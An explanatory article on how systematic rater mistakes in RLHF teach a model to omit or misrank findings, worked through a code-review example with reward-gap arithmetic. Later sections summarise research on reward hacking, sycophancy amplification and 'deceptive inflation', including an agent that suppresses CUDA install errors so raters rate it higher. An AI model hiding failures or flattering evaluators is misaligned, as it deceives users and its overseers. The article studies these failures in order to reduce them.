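# Human Error in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: How Rater Mistakes Teach a Model to Leave Out or Misrank Findings

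## How human ratings train a model, and what counts as a rater error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer. Raters, often called annotators or labelers in the literature, usually compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This procedure does not check whether the raters were right, so the model can learn to leave out a kind of true finding that they repeatedly overlook, or to produce more of something irrelevant that they repeatedly reward.

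For example, a code-review model writes a short review of the problems in each change a programmer submits. Some changes contain a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations run at the same time and their steps interleave badly. A bank's withdrawal function may check the balance and then subtract the money. If two withdrawals arrive together, both can pass the check before either subtracts anything, and the account goes below zero. Each line of the function looks correct, so raters seldom recognise the bug, even when a review points it out. A review can also point out that the variable `tmp` needs a clearer name, which a rater can check in seconds and readily accepts.

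### The three training steps

Training begins with preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label that records which one the rater preferred. In the code example, the prompt is the programmer's change, one review reports the race condition, the other complains about `tmp`, and the rater picks one. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that developers ask people to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative. A rater shown two reviews that both miss the race condition will still choose one.

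Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. They adjust it until chosen outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 as the usual statistical basis. In that model, the chance that a rater prefers one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model is mainly useful because it can score millions of outputs that no rater looks at. Its scores depend on the features that separated chosen from rejected outputs in the pairs. If reviews that mention race conditions lost more often than they deserved to, mentioning a race condition can also lower a review's score on new code.

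The last step is to train the policy, the model that will do the reviewing. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of its starting point, because they can trust the reward model only on outputs that resemble the ones raters compared. Further away, a policy can earn high scores with bad outputs, which researchers call reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, puts RLHF last of eight stages to shorten the time the policy spends training on a reward it could exploit. The penalty offers little protection against rater error in particular, because it limits good and bad changes alike.

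Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs. A setting controls how far the policy may drift from the starting copy. The labels are the same, so the policy learns a repeated rater error directly from them.

### Who the raters are and what they see

According to Lambert, professional workers produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and developers usually hire them through data vendors. He gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the developer expects to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones. Demand for specialists in coding and mathematics is so high that buyers must book them weeks ahead.

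Users also judge answers. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked them to choose. Arena, a public site for comparing models, does the same and allows a tie, and other products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Companies differ in whether they use these clicks for training or only for evaluation. By contrast, DeepSeek (2026) reports in its model card for DeepSeek V4 that its own research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for the later phase of training, by hand or automatically, and that a small portion may draw on user input.

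Developers have also hired raters by different standards. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers compared candidates' rankings with their own and tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. They did not filter by agreement, and they let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Either procedure would be little help in judging whether a rater can recognise a race condition, unless the test items happened to contain one.

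The rating screen is usually simple. Anthropic's early interface showed the rater a conversation, two replies and an eight-step scale running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers reduced each rating to a binary choice before fitting the reward model. In the code example, the rater sees the change and two reviews side by side, and the training data include only which review the rater chose.

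### Findings, misses and red herrings

A finding is one reported problem or observation, such as "Two simultaneous withdrawals can overdraw the account" or "`tmp` needs a clearer name". A class of findings contains all findings of one kind, such as every report of a race condition, whatever the program. Classes matter more than single findings because a reward model learns from many pairs at once. One overlooked bug among thousands of labels has almost no effect, but the model can learn the pattern if raters repeatedly overlook the same class.

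A miss is a rater's failure to recognise a true finding or to notice that it was left out. For example, a rater might mistake the warning about simultaneous withdrawals for a false alarm, or choose a tidy review without noticing that it never mentions the bug. The omission is probably harder to catch, because the rater would have to find the bug unaided.

A red herring is a feature or claim that raters reward although it is irrelevant or false. Complaints about naming often contain some truth, and clearer names help the next programmer, but these complaints are red herrings when a rater treats them as evidence of a careful review, because they have no bearing on whether the withdrawals work. The form of an answer can also be a red herring. Lambert lists length, formatting habits and opening words among the features that sway raters, along with flattery and agreement with the user's stated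 beliefs. A single click can combine a miss and a red herring, as when a rater dismisses the race condition and rewards the complaint about `tmp` instead.

Random errors are unrelated to the content being judged. For example, a rater might click the wrong button or forget which review was on the left. Such mistakes favour the race-condition review about as often as the naming review, so they average out over many labels. Systematic errors go in the same direction across a class of items. If most raters mistake warnings about race conditions for false alarms, ten thousand more labels from similar people will repeat the error and make it look better supported.

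Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied inconsistent raters in two RLHF datasets and found that the inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random mistakes would have moved the averages much less. However, the study covers judgements of harm, which may have no correct answer, so it doesn't show how often raters get facts wrong.

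### Error and disagreement

To call a rater's judgement an error, an auditor needs a reference label, which is the best available answer about the item. A rater who simply prefers a terse review to a chatty one, for example, has not made an error.

Whether a reference label makes sense depends on what the developers want from their raters, and Coyne distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers' label is then the reference, and the designers can overrule any rater who departs from it. Raters may instead give evidence, either about a fact, in which case the fact is the standard, or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne advises against using gold labels (reference labels that the designers write)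 to check raters who express a population's preferences or exercise authority, because no outside standard exists for judging them wrong.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on label variation, treats judgements about which output is better or more harmless as inherently subjective, and warns that merging labels into one verdict can erase real differences between people. That warning is sound for judgements about tone or politics, but it applies little when raters judge a program that demonstrably lets two withdrawals overdraw an account.

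A single click on a pair of reviews combines several kinds of judgment. Whether the race condition exists is a question of fact. Whether `tmp` is a bad name is mostly a matter of taste, although a written naming convention would make part of it checkable. Which problem the programmer should hear about first is a question of priorities. Suppose one rater understands the race condition but still chooses the naming review, because the program is a prototype that nobody will run for real customers. That rater disagrees about what matters. A second rater who chooses the same review because they think the warning is false has committed a miss, but the two raters leave the same label. Coyne's main recommendation, to split rating tasks into separate dimensions and treat each by its own standard, would let an auditor tell the two cases apart.

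Reference labels for findings of fact can come from tests, planted errors or experts. Tests are the most direct source. A programmer can send the function thousands of simultaneous withdrawals and check whether the balance ever drops below zero. A negative balance shows that the bug exists, but a test that never produces one doesn't rule the bug out, because the harmful timing may not have occurred. An auditor can also plant an error, for instance by deleting the lock that keeps withdrawals apart, and then knows that a good review should report it, although planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make by accident. Experts with plenty of time can judge findings that tests can't check, such as a flaw in an argument, but they cost more and can also be wrong.

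Taking a majority vote among raters does not reliably correct their mistakes. Coyne notes that merging labels into a single verdict can be defensible for facts, based on reasoning like that of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. He showed that a large group's majority vote is very likely to be right if its members are independent and each is right more often than not. But when raters seldom recognise a class of findings, adding more raters of the same kind makes the merged label less accurate. If independent raters are each right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 35% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 only about 2%.

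### How much training still rests on human labels

Human comparisons play a smaller part in training than they did when ChatGPT appeared. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT to the recipes of 2025. In InstructGPT, a reward model built on human comparisons drove the reinforcement learning. The 2025 recipes centred on rewards for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. In 2026, several developers train many specialist models and then teach a single general model to imitate them.

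Cost explains part of the shift. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30 and a synthetic example judged by a language model costs one to two cents. They trained three open models on equal budgets. Synthetic data gave high win rates for $200 to $400. Human data needed budgets roughly a hundred times larger to catch up on helpfulness, did not do so for every model, and never caught up on summarization. However, another language model picked the winners, and a win rate is an average over all kinds of prompts, so it could rise even if a model stopped reporting one class of findings.

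For tasks that can't be checked automatically, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge to apply. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports rubric-like criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The approach goes furthest in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where the developers drop the conventional reward model, have the policy itself judge outputs against rubrics, and say they need "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". For tasks that are easy to verify, they use rules and test cases. Code review is only partly verifiable, because a test can confirm a particular bug but cannot score a whole review.

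Other developers still use preference data. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers trained their chat specialist primarily with RLHF and added newly collected preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training texts. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human labels and used an existing open reward model, so they inherited any bias in its scores. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference labels is unknown for the latest models in general.

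Outsiders can inspect very little of the human preference data used to train models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers do not report how often raters agreed. The public datasets are modest in size. Chang and colleagues count 112,052 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 84,402 in Arena Human Preference and 38,459 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and between 63% and 77% of each remained after they removed missing, empty and degenerate responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) included HelpSteer3 and a portion of the Arena votes in its reward model's training data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same mixture. A systematic error among HelpSteer3's raters could therefore reach several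 models, though auditors can at least check the public data for it.

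## How a repeated rater error changes the reward and the model

Whether a model learns to report race conditions or leave them out depends on how often raters recognise one, which response they choose when they do and when they don't, and how hard the developers optimise against the resulting reward. A short calculation, with invented numbers for the code-review example, shows how a modest bias in the raters' choices can almost remove a class of findings from the model's output, though real training is messier.

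### From preferences to a reward gap

The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If a reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of zero corresponds to 50%, a gap of 1 to about 73% and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Solving for the gap gives

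gap = ln( P / (1 − P) )

which is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A, or the log-odds for short. If raters choose A 78 times in 100, the odds are 78 to 22 and the gap is 1.27.

Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives the training procedure from this formula. For each labelled pair, the reward model's scores imply a probability for the rater's choice, and the developer trains the model to minimize the average negative logarithm of that probability. When many raters judge the same comparison, the best-fitting gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the raters' choices, so a reward model that fits its data perfectly reproduces their split, including their mistakes. Because only differences between scores matter, a pair in which both reviews omit the race condition provides no direct information about how much a report of it is worth.

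### The detection rate at which the reward changes sign

Two reviews of the withdrawal function are alike except that review A reports the race condition and review B omits it. Let d be the detection rate, the share of raters who recognise the finding as true and notice that B lacks it. Let p be the chance that a rater who recognises the finding prefers A, and q the chance that a rater who doesn't recognise it prefers B.

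A rater recognises the finding and chooses A with probability dp. A rater fails to recognise it and chooses A anyway with probability (1 − d)(1 − q). Together,

P(A preferred) = dp + (1 − d)(1 − q)

Setting this to one half and solving for d gives the break-even detection rate:

d* = (q − ½) / (p + q − 1)

The formula assumes that p + q is greater than 1, which holds whenever recognising the finding makes a rater more likely to choose A.

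In the worked example, p is 0.9 rather than 1 because some raters who understand the bug still choose on other grounds, such as knowing that the program is only a prototype. The value of q is 0.7 because a warning that a rater doesn't understand looks like a false alarm and makes the review longer. The break-even rate is then 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. If 80% of raters recognise the race condition, raters prefer A 78% of the time and the gap is +1.27. If only 20% recognise it, they prefer A 42% of the time and the gap is −0.32, so the reward model rewards the policy for leaving out a real bug.

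The break-even rate depends heavily on q. If raters who miss the finding choose at random, q is 0.5 and the break-even rate is zero, so a few knowledgeable raters can make the gap positive. If those who miss it choose the shorter review 90% of the time, the break-even rate rises to one half. A low detection rate is therefore harmful mainly when something else biases the uninformed raters in one direction, so an auditor needs to know about that bias as well as d.

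Auditors cannot tell from preference labels alone which situation they are in. Raters would also prefer A 42% of the time if half of them recognised the bug but cared so little about it that this half chose A only 54% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a similar, general result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary to do so. Auditors can measure d separately, for instance by planting errors.

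The same arithmetic applies when raters have no use for a finding. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. Students who need the grant are then less likely to learn about it, even though nobody made a factual mistake.

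### Random mistakes and majority votes

Unlike a low detection rate, random errors shrink the reward gap without reversing its sign, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose raters would prefer review A 90% of the time, a gap of 2.20, but each label has a 20% chance of flipping. Raters then pick A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels, and the gap shrinks to 1.05. Random flips don't correct a wrong sign either, since they move a gap of −0.32 towards zero but not past it.

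Experiments consistently show that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels at random from a Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The trend found with clean labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need more samples to average out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted 25% of its labels at random, and average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 80.4%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that training still improved a model's win rate with 45% of preferences wrong but lowered it at 50%.

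That older study also found that three types of noise did about equal harm at the same rate. Auditors still have reason to check where errors fall, because win rates and RewardBench averages can both hide the loss of a whole class of findings. If race conditions appear in 1% of the test items, a model that stopped reporting them would lose at most one point.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise in reward modelling, because swapping the positions of two outputs also flips the label. Swapping would cancel a habit of clicking on the left-hand review, but it would not correct the raters' error about the race condition, because the report of it is at the same disadvantage on either side of the screen.

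A majority vote increases the lead of whichever review raters already tend to prefer, so it exaggerates a systematic error and widens the reward gap. If each of five independent raters prefers A 42% of the time, the majority prefers A only about 35% of the time, and the gap goes from −0.32 to −0.61. With a detection rate of 80%, the same vote raises A's share from 78% to about 93%. Developers who keep all five labels instead of merging them avoid this extra distortion, but not the original one. *Jury Theorems*, a philosophical survey of results on group decisions, explains that the share of correct votes among independent voters converges to the chance that one voter is correct. Adding more raters of the same kind would therefore make the estimate of 42% more precise.

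Raters are seldom fully independent, because they share instructions, software and training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, but the correlation doesn't change their average bias. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. Replacing people with language models may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that several AI judges may repeat the same mistake, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models is equivalent to about two independent votes.

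### From the reward gap to the model's behaviour

The policy can respond much more strongly than the raters did. How strongly depends on β, the setting that controls the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution for maximising the reward under this penalty. The ideal policy takes the starting probability of each output, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dividing the probability of a review that reports the race condition by the probability of one that omits it gives a simple rule:

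odds of reporting after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

With β = 0.1, the rule multiplies the gap by ten before taking the exponential. The table shows the results for a policy that reported the race condition in half of its reviews before training.

| Raters' detection rate | Raters prefer the review with the finding | Reward gap | Model reports the finding after training |
|---|---|---|---|
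| 0.20 | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| 0.30 | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.37 | 52% | +0.09 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 78% | +1.27 | over 99.9% |

Raters who choose the race-condition review 42% of the time thus produce a model that mentions the bug in one review out of 25. Near the break-even rate, a small difference between groups of raters has a large effect on the model. A rise in d from 0.30 to 0.37 moves the raters' preference by about four percentage points, which would be hard to notice from the labels, but it more than doubles the reporting rate.

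The exaggeration comes from the small value of β. At β = 1, the trained model in this example would report the race condition 42% of the time, matching the raters. *RLVF* (2024) derives a similar result for DPO-style training: the ideal policy reproduces the preferred distribution of outputs at β = 1 and exaggerates its difference from the rejected distribution at smaller values. Developers still choose small values because a strong penalty also prevents the improvements they want. When β is small, even a tiny bias can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. At β = 0.1, that increase multiplies the odds of reporting by 3.3, which would raise a reporting rate of 50% to about 77%.

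The starting rate also matters. With d = 0.2, a policy that reports the race condition in 99% of its reviews before training still reports it in about 80% afterward, while one that starts at 90% falls to about 26%. Thorough training on correct reviews before RLHF therefore gives some protection. But the rule cannot create an ability, because a policy that never finds race conditions has starting odds of zero, which no reward gap can change.

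### Red herrings and the order of findings

The calculation for a red herring is the same with the roles reversed. Suppose two reviews are identical except that one complains that `tmp` needs a clearer name. Half the raters take the complaint as evidence of care and choose the review containing it 80% of the time. The other half recognise that it is irrelevant, but only 60% of them choose the review without it, since the complaint takes little time to read. Raters then prefer the review with the complaint 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of +0.41. At β = 0.1, the odds of complaining about names grow 58-fold, so a policy that did so in 10% of its reviews would do so in about 87%. The complaint would raise the reward as long as it impressed more than a quarter of the raters.

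Raters' preference for longer answers is a real example of such a small lean. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a language model that simply prefers longer answers matches 57.1% of the human choices in Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. The paper also collects evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. A preference of 57.1% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.29, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 17. Not all of this preference is error, because longer answers are sometimes more complete.

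A model can also learn to put findings in the wrong order. Suppose both reviews report the race condition and complain about the name `tmp`, but review A starts with the race condition and review B starts with the name. Neither omits anything, so the raters' preferences are probably weaker. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the break-even detection rate is one quarter. At d = 0.2, raters prefer A 48% of the time, and after training at β = 0.1 the model puts the race condition first in only about 31% of reviews. If the race condition comes second, a programmer who reads only the first comment, or whose tool displays only the top result, will miss it just as if the review had omitted it.

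### When an error spreads to a whole class

The calculation so far has assumed that all race-condition reports share one reward gap. Whether they do depends on what the reward model learns from the training pairs. In a simplified reward model with one weight for each feature of a review, if every race-condition report shares a feature, such as the words "two requests at the same time", every training pair that contains such a report affects the same weight. If raters leaned against these reports when judging withdrawal functions, the model will also give a lower score to a warning about airline bookings, even though no rater judged one.

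Counterexamples can stop this if there are enough of them. Suppose ordinary raters with a detection rate of 0.2 judge 90% of the race-condition pairs, and specialists with a detection rate of 0.9 judge the rest. The specialists prefer the report 84% of the time, but the pooled preference is only about 46%, so a single weight shared across all programs stays negative. The specialists would have to judge about a fifth of the pairs to make it positive. If they judge only database code, and the reward model has a feature that separates database code from other programs, it can learn a reward gap of +1.66 for database code and keep −0.32 everywhere else. The specialists' judgments then correct the error in database code but not in other programs.

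The pairs often fit several explanations equally well. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. In the code example, raters may have rejected reviews that mention race conditions, reviews that contain warnings they could not check quickly, or reviews with long explanations. If these features always occur together in the training data, the data cannot determine which one should lose reward. A penalty on mentions of race conditions would not affect warnings about other bugs, but a penalty on warnings that are hard to check would also affect those about deadlocks, in which two operations wait for each other forever, and perhaps those about many security flaws.

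Outputs can also share features because the same model wrote them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared DPO training on answers from a single pair of models with training on answers from a larger pool. The accuracy of the learned reward differed by about 27% between the two settings. The researchers argue that irrelevant features emerge more easily with few generators, and they take the difference as a sign that the single pair exposed systematic signals beyond the intended preference. If one model wrote most of the race-condition reports and another wrote most of the naming reviews, a reward model could likewise associate the raters' verdict with a writing style. The experiment used general preference data, so it is still unclear how strongly this affects findings of fact.

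*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced this kind of reliance to training data. The researchers took a response, exaggerated one feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, and compared the reward model's preference with people's. They also analysed the training data of widely used reward models and found imbalances between chosen and rejected responses that would allow the models to rely on such features. To correct these imbalances, they added pairs in which the padded version is the rejected one.

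An error is unlikely to spread if it is tied to one unusual item, if other raters regularly contradict it, or if the reward model has learned from other data that race conditions matter and the pairs containing the error are too few to change that. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that noise in preference data usually depends on the item's difficulty, so mistakes are likely to accumulate in a class of difficult findings.

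### The formal result on amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about how raters affect a model's behaviour. They study a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their first theorem applies to any bounded measure of an output, including whether a review omits a race condition. They show that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated, among the starting policy's outputs, with the exponential weight that training gives each output.

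For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change in its frequency is

(share with it × share without it) × (average weight with it − average weight without it) / (overall average weight)

In the worked example with d = 0.2, a review that omits the race condition has about 25 times the weight of one that reports it. The formula gives a rise in omissions of 46 percentage points, from 50% to 96%, as the odds rule does. Because the formula multiplies the two starting shares, Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting policy which is confident in its own knowledge largely escapes amplification. This holds only if the confidence is very high compared with the weight. In the calculation above, a starting share of 99% still dropped to 80%.

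They then trace the weights back to the raters. A reward gap between outputs with the behaviour and outputs without it can come only from mixed pairs, which contain one of each. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the difference between the two groups' mean rewards equals the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the output with the behaviour. A positive average therefore means weak optimisation will make the behaviour more common.

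Their experiments test the second half of the chain, from reward to model behaviour. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap predicts whether agreement will increase or decrease. However, the researchers did not examine the people whose labels had trained the reward models, so the link from rater bias to reward rests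 on the proofs and on earlier studies. They also told the model to agree or disagree when generating the original sets of 64 answers, and ordinary answers may not divide as clearly into the two groups.

### Where the simple calculation fails

The odds rule uses one score for every review that reports the race condition and another for every review that omits it. Real reviews vary, and their averages can be misleading. Suppose 90% of the reviews that report it are clear and beat an omitting review 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so confusing that they win only 1% of the time. Raters prefer the reporting review in 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning is −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however high the overall win rate is. Weak optimisation would slightly reduce reporting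 here. At β = 0.1, however, the policy would stop producing the confusing reviews, and reporting would rise from 50% to about 98%.

Strong optimisation can also teach a model to leave out a bug even when reviews that report it score higher on average. If every review that reports the bug scores 0.5, and 19 in 20 reviews that omit it score 0 while the other scores 2, the reporting reviews score 0.4 higher on average. At β = 0.1, the policy would still choose the high-scoring omissions almost every time. A few polished reviews that impress raters but leave out the bug can therefore affect the policy more than the class average does, so an auditor should also look at the highest-scoring outputs.

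Bradley–Terry gives each output a single score, but single scores cannot represent every set of preferences. For example, raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if a different quality decides each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank outputs in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. The score of a race-condition report therefore depends on what else raters compared it with. Suppose the report beats both the naming review and a bare "looks good" 55% of the time, while the naming review beats "looks good" 95% of the time. The naming review has the higher average, and its fitted score is about 0.44 higher than the report's, even though most raters preferred the report when comparing the two directly.

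Shapira and colleagues give an upper limit on the error such a misfit can cause in the reward gap. If all the true and fitted preferences on mixed pairs lie between 20% and 80%, and they differ by two percentage points on average, the reward gap can fall short of the raters' average log-odds by at most 0.125. In the worked example, the lean towards omission at d = 0.2 is 0.32, so an error of that size could not reverse it. At d = 0.30 the lean is only 0.08, so its sign would be uncertain.

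The rule also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Developers usually stop training well before the policy reaches the mathematical optimum, so the model may still report more than 4% of race conditions at d = 0.2. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The same rater error can therefore change two models by very different amounts, even if both developers use β = 0.1.

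## Choosing what raters see, know and have time to check

In the worked example, training makes the model report race conditions more often only if more than a third of raters recognise them. Developers influence that share when they decide what the rating screen shows, how long raters have and whom to hire. A lack of code, time or expertise can keep it low even when raters have the other two. A specialist with an hour can't confirm a race condition if the screen leaves out the code that causes it, and the complete program is little help to a rater who has only three minutes or doesn't know what a lock is.

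### What the rating screen shows

The simplest screen for the code example shows only the two reviews. Raters can use it to judge whether a review is clear or polite, but they can judge its claims about the program only by how plausible they sound. If the screen also shows the programmer's change, raters can see that `tmp` is a poor name and that the withdrawal function reads the balance before subtracting. They still may not know whether the bug is real, because a lock in another file may already prevent withdrawals from overlapping. More time with the same screen won't help them tell a true warning from a false alarm. They need the surrounding code, or a test that sends many withdrawals at once and prints the final balance.

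More evidence takes raters longer to read, and it can be hard to provide. A bank may not want outside contractors to see its code, and somebody has to build a working copy of the program before anyone can run the test. Hiring experts doesn't make up for missing evidence. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports on a task in which researchers manipulated a model to leave out a pathology. Two physicians who read only the model's answers flagged almost none of them.

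In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches a policy when raters see only part of what happened, as when ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up to an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. In their mathematical model, a rater sees some observations, such as a log file, and averages the value of everything that may have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. Training on such ratings maximises how good the policy's work looks, which can differ from how good it is.

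Let J be the average true value of a policy's work and J_obs the average value it appears to have. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work, counting zero when they don't, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with a reference policy, in this case the truly best one, and define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher than the reference policy's, and J_obs is higher too.
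- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower than the reference policy's, and J is lower too.

In deceptive inflation, raters overrate the policy's work more than they would overrate the best policy's, and the work looks better to them than the best policy's would. The definition doesn't require intent. In overjustification, raters underrate the policy's work less than they would underrate the best policy's, but the work is worse because the policy has spent effort on making a good impression. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

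According to the paper's main theorem, the policy selected for looking best must show at least one of the two failures if it isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The theorem assumes that preference data is unlimited and that the same events always produce the same observations. It follows from the definitions that J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻ for any policy. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so J_obs − J is larger for it than for the best policy. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ must be lower, which is overjustification. The same result applies to DPO.

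### How hiding an error can raise a rating

The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs two pieces of software, a graphics driver and then CUDA, which lets programs compute on the graphics card. Raters see only the log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command, which discards error messages but keeps success messages. Installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points because users dislike it.

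The table uses r = 1, the assumption that raters who see a log with only the driver's success message think the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as never to have tried to install CUDA.

| What the agent did after installing the driver | What the log shows | True value | Value to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Failed and showed the error | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
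| Failed and hid the error | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped without trying | One success | 1 | −2 |

Hiding the error makes a failure worse for the user but raises its rating from −4 to −2. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An agent that shows its errors is then worth 3.5 points on average, and raters score it accurately. An agent that hides them is worth only 3.0 on average, but raters score it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it. The 1.5-point overestimate makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

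The agent gains by hiding a failure as long as raters who see the short log think the probability of a hidden failure is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, raters would have to be more than 83% sure that the agent was hiding a failure before hiding stopped benefiting it. If users hated hidden failures enough to make r = 20, that threshold would fall to 20%.

Telling raters to be more suspicious can cause the opposite failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point. Raters who are 90% sure that a short log hides a failure will score that choice at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and raters score it accurately. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that usually fails, because raters don't suspect it of hiding errors.

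In another of the paper's examples, RLHF fails to select the best agent at every level of rater suspicion except one exact value. An agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can also request a long log, which users find annoying. If the installation succeeds half the time and the penalty for the long log is 1 point, the best agent installs NumPy without the log. RLHF instead selects an agent that skips NumPy when raters put more than a 30% chance on a silent success, and one that prints the long log when they put less than 30% on it.

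Lang and colleagues tested these predictions with simulated raters. The CUDA threshold matched exactly, and the NumPy threshold failed in only four settings. They also tried correcting the reward model for what the simulated raters believed, which led to the best policy in three out of four cases, although they attribute one of the three to luck. The correction requires a full description of the raters' beliefs, which vary from person to person. Putting the missing fact on the screen seems easier. In both examples, an extra log line that always records whether the agent tried the second installation, and the result if it did, would remove the ambiguity. For the code-review model, the equivalent is a list of the tests it ran and their results, as long as the testing software writes the list and the model can't edit it.

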